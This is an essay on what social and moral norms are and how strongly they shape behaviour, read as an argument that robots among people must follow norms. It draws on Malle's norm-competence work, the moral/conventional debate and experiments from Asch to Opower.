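# How social and moral norms guide people, and why robots among people need to follow them

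## What norms are, and the argument that robots must follow them

Norms are shared expectations about what to do or not do in a given situation. People follow them and expect others to do the same. Norms govern how strangers queue, how loudly visitors talk in a library and when one person may touch another. Sociologists and economists have long studied norms to explain why people cooperate when acting selfishly would benefit them more. Psychologists have asked the narrower question of what a person must have in mind to act on a norm.

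Since the mid-2010s that narrower question has interested robot designers as well. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and a changing group of collaborators argue that norms powerfully guide human behaviour, and that robots entering human societies must therefore follow norms too. This argument moves from a fact about people to a requirement for robots, and several things have to be true for that step to hold.

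Suppose a robot delivering medication in a care home reaches the room of a resident who is getting dressed. The door is ajar and the robot's sensors detect a clear path, so it rolls in, puts the pills on the table and leaves, quickly and without touching anyone. A nurse who walked in the same way would have broken a norm, because staff there knock or call out before they enter. It is less clear whether the robot has also broken the norm or its makers have simply configured it badly.

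A *social robot* is a physical machine that acts among people and that they respond to as a participant in the situation. A welding arm behind a fence is not a social robot. The category depends on people's responses as much as on engineering, so the same delivery cart could be a social robot on a ward where patients greet it and little more than a trolley in a warehouse.

### A definition with two conditions

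Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of a community both follow it and demand that other members do. A norm's *prevalence* is how many members follow it, and its *demand* is how strongly they require it of one another. Older work calls much the same pair the "descriptive" and "injunctive" sides of a norm.

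Norms vary in strength. English speakers can call an action suggested or required, frowned upon or forbidden, and Malle and colleagues found in preliminary research that people largely agree on how to order such terms from weak to strong. "Action" here includes omissions, mental acts and bringing about an outcome.

A year later Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put the definition into a compact form, N = (S, C, A, D_f, P). One of their own examples is a nurse-assistant robot that has to learn to announce itself when it brings medication to a patient's room, so the care home needs little adapting:

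- S is the community in which the norm holds, here the staff and residents of this home.
- C is the context: delivering medication to an occupied room.
- A is the action, which is to announce oneself before entering.
- D_f is a "deontic" operator, that is, one concerned with obligation and permission, together with its force f. It runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. A home that takes privacy seriously might put knocking at +0.8.
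- P is prevalence. If nine in ten members of staff do announce themselves, P is 0.9.

The values +0.8 and 0.9 are illustrations, not measurements. The two papers also use different scales. The 2019 scale ran from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Doubling a value on that scale and subtracting 1 converts it to the later scale, so 0.8 becomes +0.6.

The context, C, can separate instructions that seem to contradict each other. In the 2020 example, the robot first learns to be quiet in a patient's room, and later learns to announce itself there when it is delivering medication. The later instruction covers a narrower context, and Malle and colleagues handle such cases by splitting contexts rather than by weakening norms. They also leave most actions without a value of D_f in most contexts, meaning that those actions have no bearing on those contexts. A value of 0, by contrast,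 means that the community permits the action.

Malle and colleagues treat obligation as a relation between an action and a context. They also considered writing a norm as a conditional, "if C, then A is obligatory", but noted that this form has drawbacks for reasoning about obligation. An ordinary logical conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false, so any rule, however absurd, would hold for a room that nobody ever enters. Treating obligation as a relation avoids this problem.

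P, the prevalence of a norm, is the weakest part of the scheme. It is defined as how many people obey the norm, but in their experiments Malle and colleagues measure it by the share of participants who say that a norm applies to a pictured scene. That share measures agreement about the norm, which can differ widely from obedience to it.

### Habits, preferences, values and laws

The demand condition separates norms from things that many people happen to do. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody requires it of anyone else, so this is a widespread preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm because customers expect it of one another. Collective habits, like preferences, are not norms. People walk upright because their anatomy makes it convenient, and a robot that observed this regularity would be mistaken to conclude that walking upright is obligatory.

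It is hard to tell from the outside whether people are following a norm or merely doing the same thing. Malle and colleagues give the example of a beach on a hot day, where many people eat ice cream and many wait at the ice-cream stand, but only the waiting follows a norm. An observer has three clues to this. People wait in much the same orderly way, whereas they eat in all sorts of ways. They wait even though everyone would rather order on arrival. And if somebody pushes in, others object.

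Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity are broader than norms. A norm names an action in a context, while many actions in many contexts can serve one value. For example, knocking at a resident's door when bringing her pills is one of the norms through which a care home expresses the value of respect for her dignity. The difference matters for a machine because an instruction to "respect dignity" does not specify that it should knock.

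Laws and norms overlap, but they are not the same. A law is enacted by a legislature or other authority and can remain in force even if almost everybody ignores it, whereas a norm exists only if people follow it and demand that others do too. A community may tolerate some things its laws forbid and demand many things no law mentions, such as knocking before entering. This difference matters to robot designers because lawyers can look up laws, but most norms are not written down.

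Malle and colleagues hold that a norm that has needed no sanctions is no less of a norm. *Sanctions* are responses that make a violation unpleasant for the violator, from a frown to a punishment. Some theorists have made them part of what a norm is. On that account, a community has no norm against reading other people's letters if nobody there has ever done it and so nobody has had to complain. Malle and colleagues seem right to reject this consequence. But if nobody has ever voiced the demand, then "demand" in the definition has to mean what people *would* require of one another if someone were about to read another person's letter, and an observer cannot see that. People seldom praise one another for meeting a norm, and when they comply with a prohibition there is usually no behaviour to watch. So the better a community keeps a prohibition, the less evidence a newcomer, human or robot,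 has of it.

The opposite case is a norm that people widely demand and widely break. Suppose everyone in the care home, when asked, insists that staff must knock, but hardly anybody on the night shift does. Malle and colleagues note that when norms change, strong demand sometimes lingers after prevalence has begun to fall. Yet their definition requires that a "sufficient number" of people follow the instruction, and they set no figure. On a strict reading, if knocking became rare enough, it would stop being a norm even though everyone still demanded it. The five-part form handles this case better because it can record a high D_f next to a low P, but it provides no rule for whether a robot should knock, as people demand, or walk in, as most of the night staff do.

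Conversely, some norms carry only modest demand, but nearly everyone follows them out of self-interest. As a first approximation, Malle and colleagues propose that demand rises linearly with prevalence and with other factors, such as the severity of the consequences, though they concede that nobody knows the exact relationship.

### Moral and conventional rules

People who object to an unannounced entry might see it as bad manners or as a wrong done to the resident. Psychologists have argued for half a century over whether those are two different kinds of judgement. The answer affects who, if anyone, could permit a robot to enter without knocking.

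The modern debate starts with the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, his predecessors Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg held that young children see all rules alike, as things adults impose. For Kohlberg, a small child understands "wrong" as little more than "likely to bring punishment". From the 1970s, Turiel tested this view by describing a misdeed to children and asking whether it would still be wrong if the teacher or principal said there was no rule against it, or if it happened in another school, country or time. He also asked them why it was wrong.

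Children said that hitting, stealing or destroying another child's things would be wrong whatever the authorities said and wherever it happened, and they pointed to the harm. They said that chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name would be fine if the rule changed, and they explained such rules by custom, authority or the need for order. Most children made this distinction by their fourth birthday. Turiel concluded that *moral* rules concern harm, justice and rights and hold independently of authority, while *conventional* rules coordinate social life and hold only where somebody has adopted them.

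The most direct challenge concerns harm. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, pointed out that nearly all the harmful acts in this research were of the schoolyard sort, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing, and that researchers had used such examples even with imprisoned murderers. They wrote scenarios about adult matters and put them to 1,635 volunteers online. Each volunteer read one scenario, said whether the act was OK and rated it from 0 to 9, then did the same for an altered version. In one pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive pupil although the law and her principal forbid it; in the altered version, no law forbids it and the principal has told her she may. If harmful acts are wrong independently of authority, the change should not affect the volunteers' judgments.

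| Act | Say it is OK when nobody has prohibited it | Say it is OK when an authority has prohibited it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse of commando trainees in mock interrogations | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Hair-pulling | 14% | 4% |

Lifting the prohibition raised acceptance by 10 to 49 percentage points. Distance in time also mattered. About half of the participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, while roughly a tenth accepted the same punishment on a modern ship. The gap was small for slavery, which 11% accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South.

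These figures call for caution because the volunteers selected themselves, most of them lived in the United States, and the order of the two versions affected the answers in most of the scenarios. In four of the six comparisons in the table, a majority still condemned the act once the prohibition was gone. The study undermines the strong claim that people who recognise an act as wrong and harmful will therefore treat it as wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say. But it does not show that people treat harm as a matter of etiquette.

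Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza replied that Kelly and colleagues had tested the wrong claim. They argued that people give the moral pattern of answers about a harmful act when they see it as an injustice or a violation of someone's rights. That would explain the answers about commandos, since a trainee whose superiors have approved a harsh exercise may be hurt without being wronged. Their partial replication also found some weaker effects. Stich, Fessler and Kelly report in *On the Morality of Harm* that 16% of people in the new data condemned the modern whipping but accepted the historical one, compared with 41% in the old data, while the results for military training were identical.

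Stich and colleagues answer that both sets of data still contain people who call an act wrong and harmful and then excuse it once an authority approves. They also point out that some rights are local and alterable, such as the right to drive at 15, which New Zealand granted at the time and India did not. The conclusion that no authority can set rights aside follows only if people have universal and inalienable rights in mind. In that case, the reply they are answering shows little more than that people reason consistently from what they believe, and harm would play no part in the explanation. The two sides largely agree that harm alone does not make a rule moral in people's eyes. Whether people think somebody has been wronged appears to matter more.

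Other critics have made the opposite objection, pointing to acts that harm nobody but that people still moralise. In the 1980s, Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, judged it a grave and apparently moral offence for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel's side replied that the participants did see harm there, because they believed the son's meal would deprive his father's soul of salvation. Jonathan Haidt then devised offensive but harmless cases, such as a family eating its own dead dog, and asked people whether anyone was hurt. Poorer participants in both Brazil and the United States tended to moralise such acts, and social class made more difference than country. Haidt's questions differed from Turiel's, which weakened the comparison, but two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues kept close to Turiel's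 wording and still found the moral pattern in people's answers about acts they themselves called harmless.

Some evidence still supports Turiel. Royzman (2011) cites earlier experiments on spitting at a dinner table and incest between siblings, in which perceived harm was a better predictor of people's tendency to moralise than negative feeling was. Some sceptics go further than Kelly and colleagues. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys work that has led many researchers to doubt that moral judgement is a distinct kind of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether Turiel's questions identify moral judgements and whether his definition of morality holds across cultures.

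It seems safest, then, to use the two labels for the ends of a range. A *social norm* holds in a community because its members expect it of one another, as with queueing. A *moral norm* is one whose breach people judge wrong in itself, typically because it harms or wrongs someone. Knocking has something of both. If it were only house etiquette, the manager of the home could abolish it, and the robot's supplier could switch it off on her instruction. But knocking also protects a woman who is getting dressed. It is not obvious that the manager may remove that protection, and the resident is the person whose permission would count. A robot that treats every norm as a setting for its owner to adjust will get the moral side of knocking wrong.

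### From human norms to a demand on robots

The full argument for norm-conforming robots has four premises and a conclusion. Malle and his collaborators state some of these and leave others implicit.

1. Human communities depend on norms.
2. Robots are entering situations that norms govern.
3. People in those situations apply the norms to robots.
4. When a robot violates a norm, the violation is costly.
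5. Robots that enter human communities must therefore behave in norm-conforming ways.

Malle and colleagues write that no human community can exist without norms, and that many past communities with poor systems of norms have died out. They cite a single book on the evolution of religion for the historical claim. Malle explains why communities need norms in an earlier and plainer article, Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). Norms guide people's actions, make other people's conduct predictable, and coordinate who does what. Bands of nomadic hunters needed all this to share food and small shelters, and the rise of farming multiplied the need, because settled people had land, tools and specialised roles to regulate.

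Even if all this is true, it shows that a community needs norms, not that everything within it has to follow them. Toddlers, dogs and confused tourists break norms daily and communities survive, in part because someone else is responsible for the toddler and the dog. The 2019 paper extends the argument to machines by describing communities that include humans and machines "as partners". This step depends heavily on the word "partners", which implies sharing the work of coordination. A hospital lift also operates among people who are following norms, but it doesn't share that work.

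The least controversial premise is that robots are entering such situations. Malle and colleagues mention health care, education and security. But as the lift shows, being among people is not enough to make a machine subject to their norms, so the argument depends on whether people apply those norms to robots. The 2020 paper predicts that people in these domains will expect robots to follow the relevant norms, as they expect of each other. This prediction could be wrong. The resident might regard the robot that rolled in on her as a faulty appliance, feel no more affronted than she would by a door that will not close, and direct her complaint at the manager. Somebody would then reprogram the robot to knock, but the norm would have applied to the manager all along, who broke it through the robot.

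Malle and colleagues predict that robots which do not follow norms are unlikely to benefit human communities, may cause damage, and will not win people's trust. These predictions need not come true together, since people can distrust a useful robot or trust a dangerous one. Each also needs different evidence: measures of how well the robot does its job, records of injury or loss, and studies of how people regard it afterwards.

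Malle's earlier essay also argues that a robot that knew a community's norms could predict what people there were about to do, since norms constrain so much of human behaviour. That is a good reason for a robot to know norms, but not a reason to obey them. A pickpocket, for example, can use the same knowledge to predict what people will do while breaking the norm against theft.

The conclusion requires only *norm-conforming behaviour*, which is behaviour that matches the norm, whatever produces it. A robot that sounds a chime at every doorway conforms to the norm about knocking even if nothing in its software represents residents, privacy or rooms. It does not comply with the norm by the stricter standard of the 2019 paper, under which compliance means acting on a norm because one knows that others follow and demand it. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) also go beyond conformity in *Networks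 of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, arguing that robots in the role of collaborator or social partner need a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. The later papers call it *norm competence*, and the fullest sense of the term adds the ability to settle conflicts between norms. The five-step argument does not show that robots need this competence. It would have to add that mere conformity breaks down in practice, for instance because the chime wakes a sleeping resident.

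The word "must" can mean at least three things here. It may mean that following norms is useful, because a robot that ignores them will do its work badly when people block it, avoid it or turn it off. In this sense, the requirement can be stronger or weaker and can have exceptions. The robot that didn't knock delivered the pills sooner, and where a norm is weak and the time saved is valuable, breaking the norm may be more useful than following it.

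The claim that robots must follow norms may instead mean that people will not tolerate or trust a robot unless it does. This depends on people applying their norms to robots, which researchers can test by having robots break norms in front of people and observing how they react. People might also accept a robot that breaks norms if they expect little of machines.

"Must" may instead state a moral requirement. The duty would then presumably fall on those who build and deploy the robot, since none of the premises establishes that the robot has duties of its own. A moral requirement also cannot extend to every norm, because a practice can meet the definition of a norm without being good. If the staff and residents of a home all follow and demand the practice of serving foreign-born residents last, the practice meets both conditions and has a high D_f and a high P. In Robohub, Malle says that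 a robot should learn the norms of its community, just as a newborn does. That is a fair account of where a robot's norms will come from, but it leaves open whether the robot's makers ought to let it act on all of them.

The three readings lead to different judgments about the resident who was getting dressed. The robot did its job, so there is little to complain about on grounds of usefulness. If she now keeps her door locked against it, acceptance has suffered. If she never minded, because she thinks of the robot as furniture, there may still be a moral objection to a home that sends a machine with a camera into her bedroom unannounced.

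## How far norms change what people do

The argument for norm-conforming robots starts with the claim, made by Malle and colleagues, that norms powerfully guide human behaviour. To measure how much the norm of knocking affects care home staff, a researcher would have to know how often the same staff would knock if nobody expected it, but researchers can't remove the norm to find out. Experimenters have instead surrounded people with a group that agrees, altered the look of a place, or told people what others do, none of which quite measures a norm's effect.

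### Agreement in the laboratory

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran one of the earliest of these experiments in the 1930s, with a few dozen people. He sat them in a dark room, showed them a fixed point of light, and asked them to estimate how far it moved. The light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People who made their estimates alone each settled on their own range. When two or three people called out their estimates together, they converged on a shared range, which Sherif called a norm, and they mostly kept to it when he later tested them alone.

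In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked participants an unambiguous question: which of three lines matched a fourth? Everyone else in the room was working with him, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. Asch's 123 participants went along with the error on 36.8% of those trials. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) reviewed earlier work and reported an average of 25% across 44 close replications. They then ran the experiment again.

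Franzen and Mader recruited participants on the campus of the University of Bern and analysed data from 202 of them. Each participant sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines. When the confederates answered correctly, almost no participant made a mistake. When the confederates answered wrongly, 33% of participants' answers were also wrong, ranging from 10% to 47% on individual trials. Franzen and Mader also paid a randomly chosen half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and that group's error rate was 25%. The money may have made people look harder, or made them more willing to stand out. Either way, the small payment removed about a quarter of the effect.

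*Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article critical of how psychologists retell Asch, reports that about 75% of his participants yielded to the group at least once, but roughly 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent. His results are therefore evidence of both the power of groups and the limits of that power.

Opinions moved at least as much as judgements of length. Franzen and Mader asked the same participants five questions about Swiss politics and randomly varied the confederates' answers. When the confederates wanted trade unions to have more power, 72% of participants wanted this too, compared with 29% when the confederates were opposed. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. The questions were mild, and many participants may never have thought about them before. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and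 Hatemi, 2018) reports a smaller experiment with 58 people, in which 38% changed their view of a local political issue after a group discussion, but only 8% did so after reading material that contradicted them.

So groups influence people, but that influence may not come from norms. A norm requires a community whose members follow an instruction and demand that one another follow it. No community in Bern requires its members to misjudge lines, and the confederates asked nothing of the person in the fifth seat. McDonald and Crandall (2015) distinguish two ways other people's conduct can influence someone. In "informational social influence", people treat what others do as evidence and sincerely hold the view they end up with. Under "normative group pressure", they respond to what the group considers appropriate, and their conformity is more guarded and often conflicted.

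Sherif's dark room fits the first description. Participants had no better evidence than one another's estimates, and they kept using them when no one else was there to please. Psychologists usually put Asch's participants under the second, because many gave answers aloud that they could see were false. Even then, the norm would be something like "do not contradict a whole room of strangers", and Asch did not show that anyone demands this. His experiment is better evidence that people dislike standing apart from a group, a dislike that can also lead them to follow real norms. Later experimenters have replaced the confederates with robots, so the distinction matters for machines too.

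### Litter and towels

Outside the laboratory, researchers can count what people do when they do not know they are being studied. In 1990 Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren published a series of experiments on littering. In the best known, they either littered a parking garage or swept it clean, put handbills under the windscreen wipers of the parked cars, and watched whether returning drivers threw the handbills on the ground. As each driver approached, someone working with the researchers walked past and either dropped a handbill or kept walking.

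In the littered garage, 32% of drivers littered when the confederate walked by without littering and 54% when he dropped his handbill. In the clean garage, the figures were 14% and 6%. Seeing him litter thus went with more littering in the dirty garage and, if anything, less in the clean one. Cialdini and his colleagues explained this by attention. When people see a man drop paper, they notice the state of the floor, which shows them what others do there. According to this "focus theory", a norm affects what people do mainly when something has brought it to mind.

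Differences of 18 and 48 percentage points between a dirty garage and a clean one are large, but they may not come entirely from a norm. A driver can reason that one more handbill makes no difference to a filthy floor, which is a judgement about consequences. The state of the floor also shows drivers only how common littering is, and nobody in the garage told them what to do.

In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) compared hotel bathroom signs asking guests to reuse their towels. One sign made the usual appeal to the environment, and another said that most guests reuse theirs. In the first of two experiments, about 44% of guests who read the sign about other guests reused their towels, against 35% of those who read the environmental appeal. The message about other guests worked best when it described people in the guest's own immediate setting, such as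 earlier occupants of the same room.

The result became a standard example of the power of norms, but it has not held up well. Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter repeated the experiment in two German hotels and reported in 2014 that any sign raised reuse, but the sign about other guests did no better than the environmental appeal. German guests already reused their towels at a high rate, which left less room for improvement. In 2016 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Tahira Jamil and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers pooled seven towel studies and concluded that the combined data still favoured an effect of the norm message. The difference in dispute is a few percentage points.

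### Electricity, in kilowatt-hours

Household electricity use provides the best field evidence, because meters record what people do and researchers can randomise who gets which letter. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read the meters and hung notes on people's doors. Each note gave the household's recent use, some tips for saving energy, and the neighbourhood average, which showed what was common. On half the notes, chosen at random, a researcher also drew a face to show approval or disapproval, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more.

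| Household before the first note | Note | Before (kWh a day) | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Comparison and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Comparison and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Heavy electricity users cut back when they learned how their use compared with the average, but light users used more. Adding a hand-drawn smile seemed to prevent that increase. Among households that got only the comparison, 64 heavy users saved 1.22 kWh a day each, or 78 kWh in all, while 79 light users used an extra 0.89 kWh each, or 70 kWh in all. The net saving was about 8 kWh a day across the 143 households, or 0.05 kWh per household. Among households that also got a hand-drawn face, the net saving was 0.62 kWh a day per household.

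One weakness of the experiment was that every household got a note. A household whose meter reading is unusually high one fortnight, perhaps because of visitors, will tend to drift back towards the average even without a note, and unusually low readings will tend to rise. This drift could produce some of the fall among heavy users and the rise among light ones. It cannot explain a difference between light users with and without the smile, because the smiles were assigned at random. That difference was 0.65 kWh a day in the first week, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45, so chance could easily account for it. Over the next three weeks the difference was 0.88 kWh a day with a standard error of about 0.43, just past the usual threshold for significance. By then Schultz and colleagues had dropped 41 households that had crossed the average between readings.

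In a much larger set of trials that followed, the software company Opower mailed households, on behalf of American utilities, letters that compared their electricity use with that of neighbours in similar homes. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed these randomised trials, which covered 600,000 households, some of which got no letters. The letters cut electricity use by 2.0% on average, by 6.3% among the heaviest-using tenth of households and by 0.3% among the lightest-using tenth.

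The light users in these trials did not increase their energy use. Opower's letters also graded households with marks of approval, which might have prevented a rise. To test this, Allcott compared households just on either side of the cut-off between two grades, which are alike in everything except the grade. The grades made no significant difference to whether light users increased their use. The rise that Schultz and colleagues saw may have been partly drift, or it may have been caused by a kind of message that Opower did not send. In either case, the evidence that marks of approval prevent such a rise is thin.

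J-PAL's *Opower* summarises twelve Opower programmes and reports an average saving of 0.62 kWh a day per household, or about 226 kWh a year. For a household that uses 31 kWh a day, that is a 2% cut, about the same as switching off a 60-watt bulb for ten hours each day. Opower was sending letters to 6.2 million households in 2012, and if each saved the average amount, together they saved about 1.4 billion kWh a year. Allcott calculates that a utility would have to raise its prices by 11 to 20% to get the same short-run effect. The letters are good value for money, but the savings suggest that people respond only modestly to their neighbours' example.

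The savings also outlasted the letters. Households at first responded to each letter and then slipped back until the next one came. But Allcott and Rogers (2014) found in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* that when some utilities stopped sending letters after two years, the effect faded by only 10 to 20% a year. A household saving 0.62 kWh a day when the letters stopped would still save 0.50 to 0.56 kWh a day one year later. This looks like a change of habit. It is less clear how much of the change came from the comparison with neighbours, since the letters also gave advice and reminded people that electricity costs money.

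### People underrate the effect on themselves

Asking people what moves them may not reveal how much norms influence them. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 810 Californians that asked how much various considerations mattered in their decision to save energy. Respondents ranked the example of other people last, yet their beliefs about how much others conserved predicted their own reported conservation better than any of the other beliefs did.

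The survey result could also arise because people who save energy assume that their neighbours do too. The researchers therefore added a field experiment that gave households different reasons to conserve. The message about neighbours changed behaviour more than the others did, and people again underestimated its influence on them. Farrow (2017), in *Social Norms and Pro-environmental Behavior*, reviews similar findings and suggests that norms work largely through quick, intuitive responses that people do not notice in themselves.

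Interviews are a poor guide to the strength of a norm because people can be wrong about why they follow it. A nurse may sincerely say that she knocks out of consideration for the resident, when in fact she knocks because her colleagues do.

### Norm messages under correction

Individual experiments are weak evidence that norms change behavior "powerfully", because researchers and journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. This preference distorts the published results of small studies most. Effect size is measured here by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect. In a trial with 180 people, half of whom see a message, *d* must be about 0.3 to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.1, the published trials will mostly be those in which chance tripled the measured effect.

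In *Effectiveness and context dependency of social norm interventions*, Mundt, Batzke and colleagues (2024) report putting up pictures of a stick figure in women's restrooms, with messages about what people do and ought to do about paper towels. Paper use fell by *d* = 0.48 at a German university (179 participants) and by *d* = 0.32 at a Christmas market (183 participants). Effects like these would justify strong claims about norms if they were typical.

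Messages about social norms change health behaviour only slightly on average. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 randomised studies with 85,759 participants. The messages concerned subjects such as diet, drinking, vaccination, cancer screening and doctors' prescribing, and typically told people how many others already did the healthy thing. The average effect was *d* = 0.14, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the message would do better than a randomly chosen person who did not about 54% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

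Papakonstantinou and colleagues then corrected for missing studies using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many statistical models to the same results. Some models correct for unsuccessful studies going unpublished or for small studies exaggerating effects, and others make no correction. The method averages the models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The corrected effect was 0.01, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.09. The researchers conclude that norm messages do not improve health behaviour and that public health bodies should try other approaches.

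Analyses in related fields found similar results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected a large collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices, and found no evidence of an overall effect. This is only indirect evidence about norm messages, which are one kind of nudge. *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions* is more directly relevant because it covers 144 estimates of the effects of attempts to make households behave in more climate-friendly ways, including by comparing them with their neighbours. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.09 standard deviations to 0.00.

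That last figure seems to conflict with Opower's 2% saving, which comes from randomised trials too large for the result to depend on luck. Part of the discrepancy comes from the units. In San Marcos, the standard deviation of household electricity use was about 47% of the average. If Opower's customers varied as much, a 2% saving would be a *d* of about 0.04. Most experiments could not detect an effect this small, and it lies inside the interval that Papakonstantinou and colleagues give for health, but it can still be worth a utility's money.

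Averages also hide variety. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects to summing up such studies in one corrected number, since different messages aimed at different people cannot all have the same effect. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also urged researchers to ask under what conditions nudges work. The health data support this view. Even after correction, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 around their average of 0.01. If they follow a bell curve, about one message in eight has an effect above 0.2, and about as many do comparable harm. In one trial with some 5,000 healthcare professionals, letters comparing their prescribing with that of their peers had an effect of 0.34. In another, a line about other patients did not make American veterans more likely to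 keep their appointments. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no type of message, audience or behaviour that reliably distinguished the messages that worked.

Their collection also mostly tests messages about what others do (P, in the terms used for robots) rather than what others think people should do (D_f). Of the 89 studies, 79 used the first kind of message, four used the second, and six combined the two. Few checked whether the messages changed readers' beliefs about the norm, and a message can hardly change behaviour through beliefs it leaves unchanged. Sarah Flecke, one of the researchers, told the University of Innsbruck that the result does not mean communicating through norms never works, but she advised policymakers to be cautious about relying on it.

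### The pull of a norm already in force

The effect of a message about a norm is separate from the effect of the norm itself. Suppose nine in ten of the care home's staff already knock, and the manager puts up a poster that says so. If knocking rises to 91%, the poster has had an effect of one percentage point. The norm might still be the reason for most of the other 90, because new staff saw their colleagues knock, residents objected when somebody forgot, and most staff now knock without thinking. A trial of the poster would miss the norm's own effect, because staff on the wards without a poster would be living under the same norm.

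In nearly every study in the meta-analyses, the people who aren't told about a norm still live with it. A woman whose screening invitation does not mention that seven in ten of her neighbours attended still lives among those neighbours. The corrected figures are therefore strong evidence that leaflets about norms have little effect, but only weak evidence that the norms themselves do. A robot on a ward will encounter settled practice rather than leaflets, so the argument for robots following norms depends on how much settled practice affects what people do.

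It is hard to measure how far norms change what people do. The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They combined 15 behaviours, such as singing, eating and flirting, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Some participants rated how appropriate each of the 150 combinations was, and others rated how common it was. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.84). Kissing, for example, is both more common and considered more appropriate at a party than in a job interview.

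A correlation that high would be surprising if norms had no effect on behaviour. But as Eriksson and colleagues point out, the influence can also run the other way, because people tend to infer that what is common must be acceptable. Self-interest also plays a part, since an applicant has her own reasons not to sing in a job interview. The participants also estimated how common each act was, so the ratings are not counts of actual behaviour.

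Introducing a rule where none existed would give better evidence that norms cause behavior. Simon Gächter and colleagues came close to this in experiments where most people obeyed an arbitrary rule even though obeying left them worse off. Cialdini's garage experiment also offers partial evidence, because littering more than doubled when he changed what people could see others had done. These experiments don't measure how much of ordinary behavior is due to norms. It is reasonable to believe that a norm in force influences people far more than a sentence about it does, but nobody has measured the difference.

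### Tight and loose societies

If norms strongly influence behavior, people should behave differently where norms differ. In a 2011 study of 33 nations, Michele Gelfand and colleagues called societies with strong norms and little tolerance for deviation *tight*, and those with weak norms and high tolerance *loose*. Pakistan and Malaysia were among the tightest, and Ukraine and Estonia among the loosest. Tight societies tended to have a history of threats such as war, disease and scarcity. This fits the idea that strict coordination helps people survive such threats, although a correlation across 33 countries cannot prove it.

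Eriksson and colleagues took all ten of their situations and twelve of their 15 behaviours from Gelfand's study. They found strong agreement between societies. Almost everywhere, people put the 150 combinations of situation and behaviour in roughly the same order, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed about what was wrong with an act. For example, they judged that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, kissing in a job interview is vulgar, and reading a newspaper at the cinema makes no sense.

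Societies differed mainly in strictness. Eriksson and colleagues scored each one on how far its people put care, fairness and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity. The scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point was associated with a rise of 0.28 in the average rating of appropriateness, a difference of about 0.9 on a six-point scale between the two extremes. The more permissive societies were loose only on average, since they tolerated vulgarity more but judged inconsiderate behaviour more harshly.

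A robot could therefore take most of its list of contexts and actions from one country to the next, but it would have to relearn how strongly people feel about them. However, the survey covered everyday acts in public places, not acts such as entering a bedroom, where practices may differ more.

Norms also change slowly. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings from 22 societies with those Gelfand's team had collected between 2000 and 2003. Overall permissiveness had risen by only 0.03 points. Ratings of some behaviours had changed more, and in the same direction in nearly every society. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, by an average of 0.56 points, and the rating for listening to music on headphones had risen by 0.48. Ratings had fallen by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. People had generally become stricter about vulgar acts, although Eriksson and colleagues had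 predicted the opposite. One explanation they offer is that people have become more sensitive to giving offence.

The samples are a reason for some caution, since most participants were students or other volunteers whom local researchers could easily reach, and their average age was 27. Two measurements twenty years apart also cannot show whether the change was gradual or sudden. The ratings measure what people approve of, so they cannot show whether people in those 22 societies flirt or argue less than they did.

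## Why people comply, and how they know what is expected

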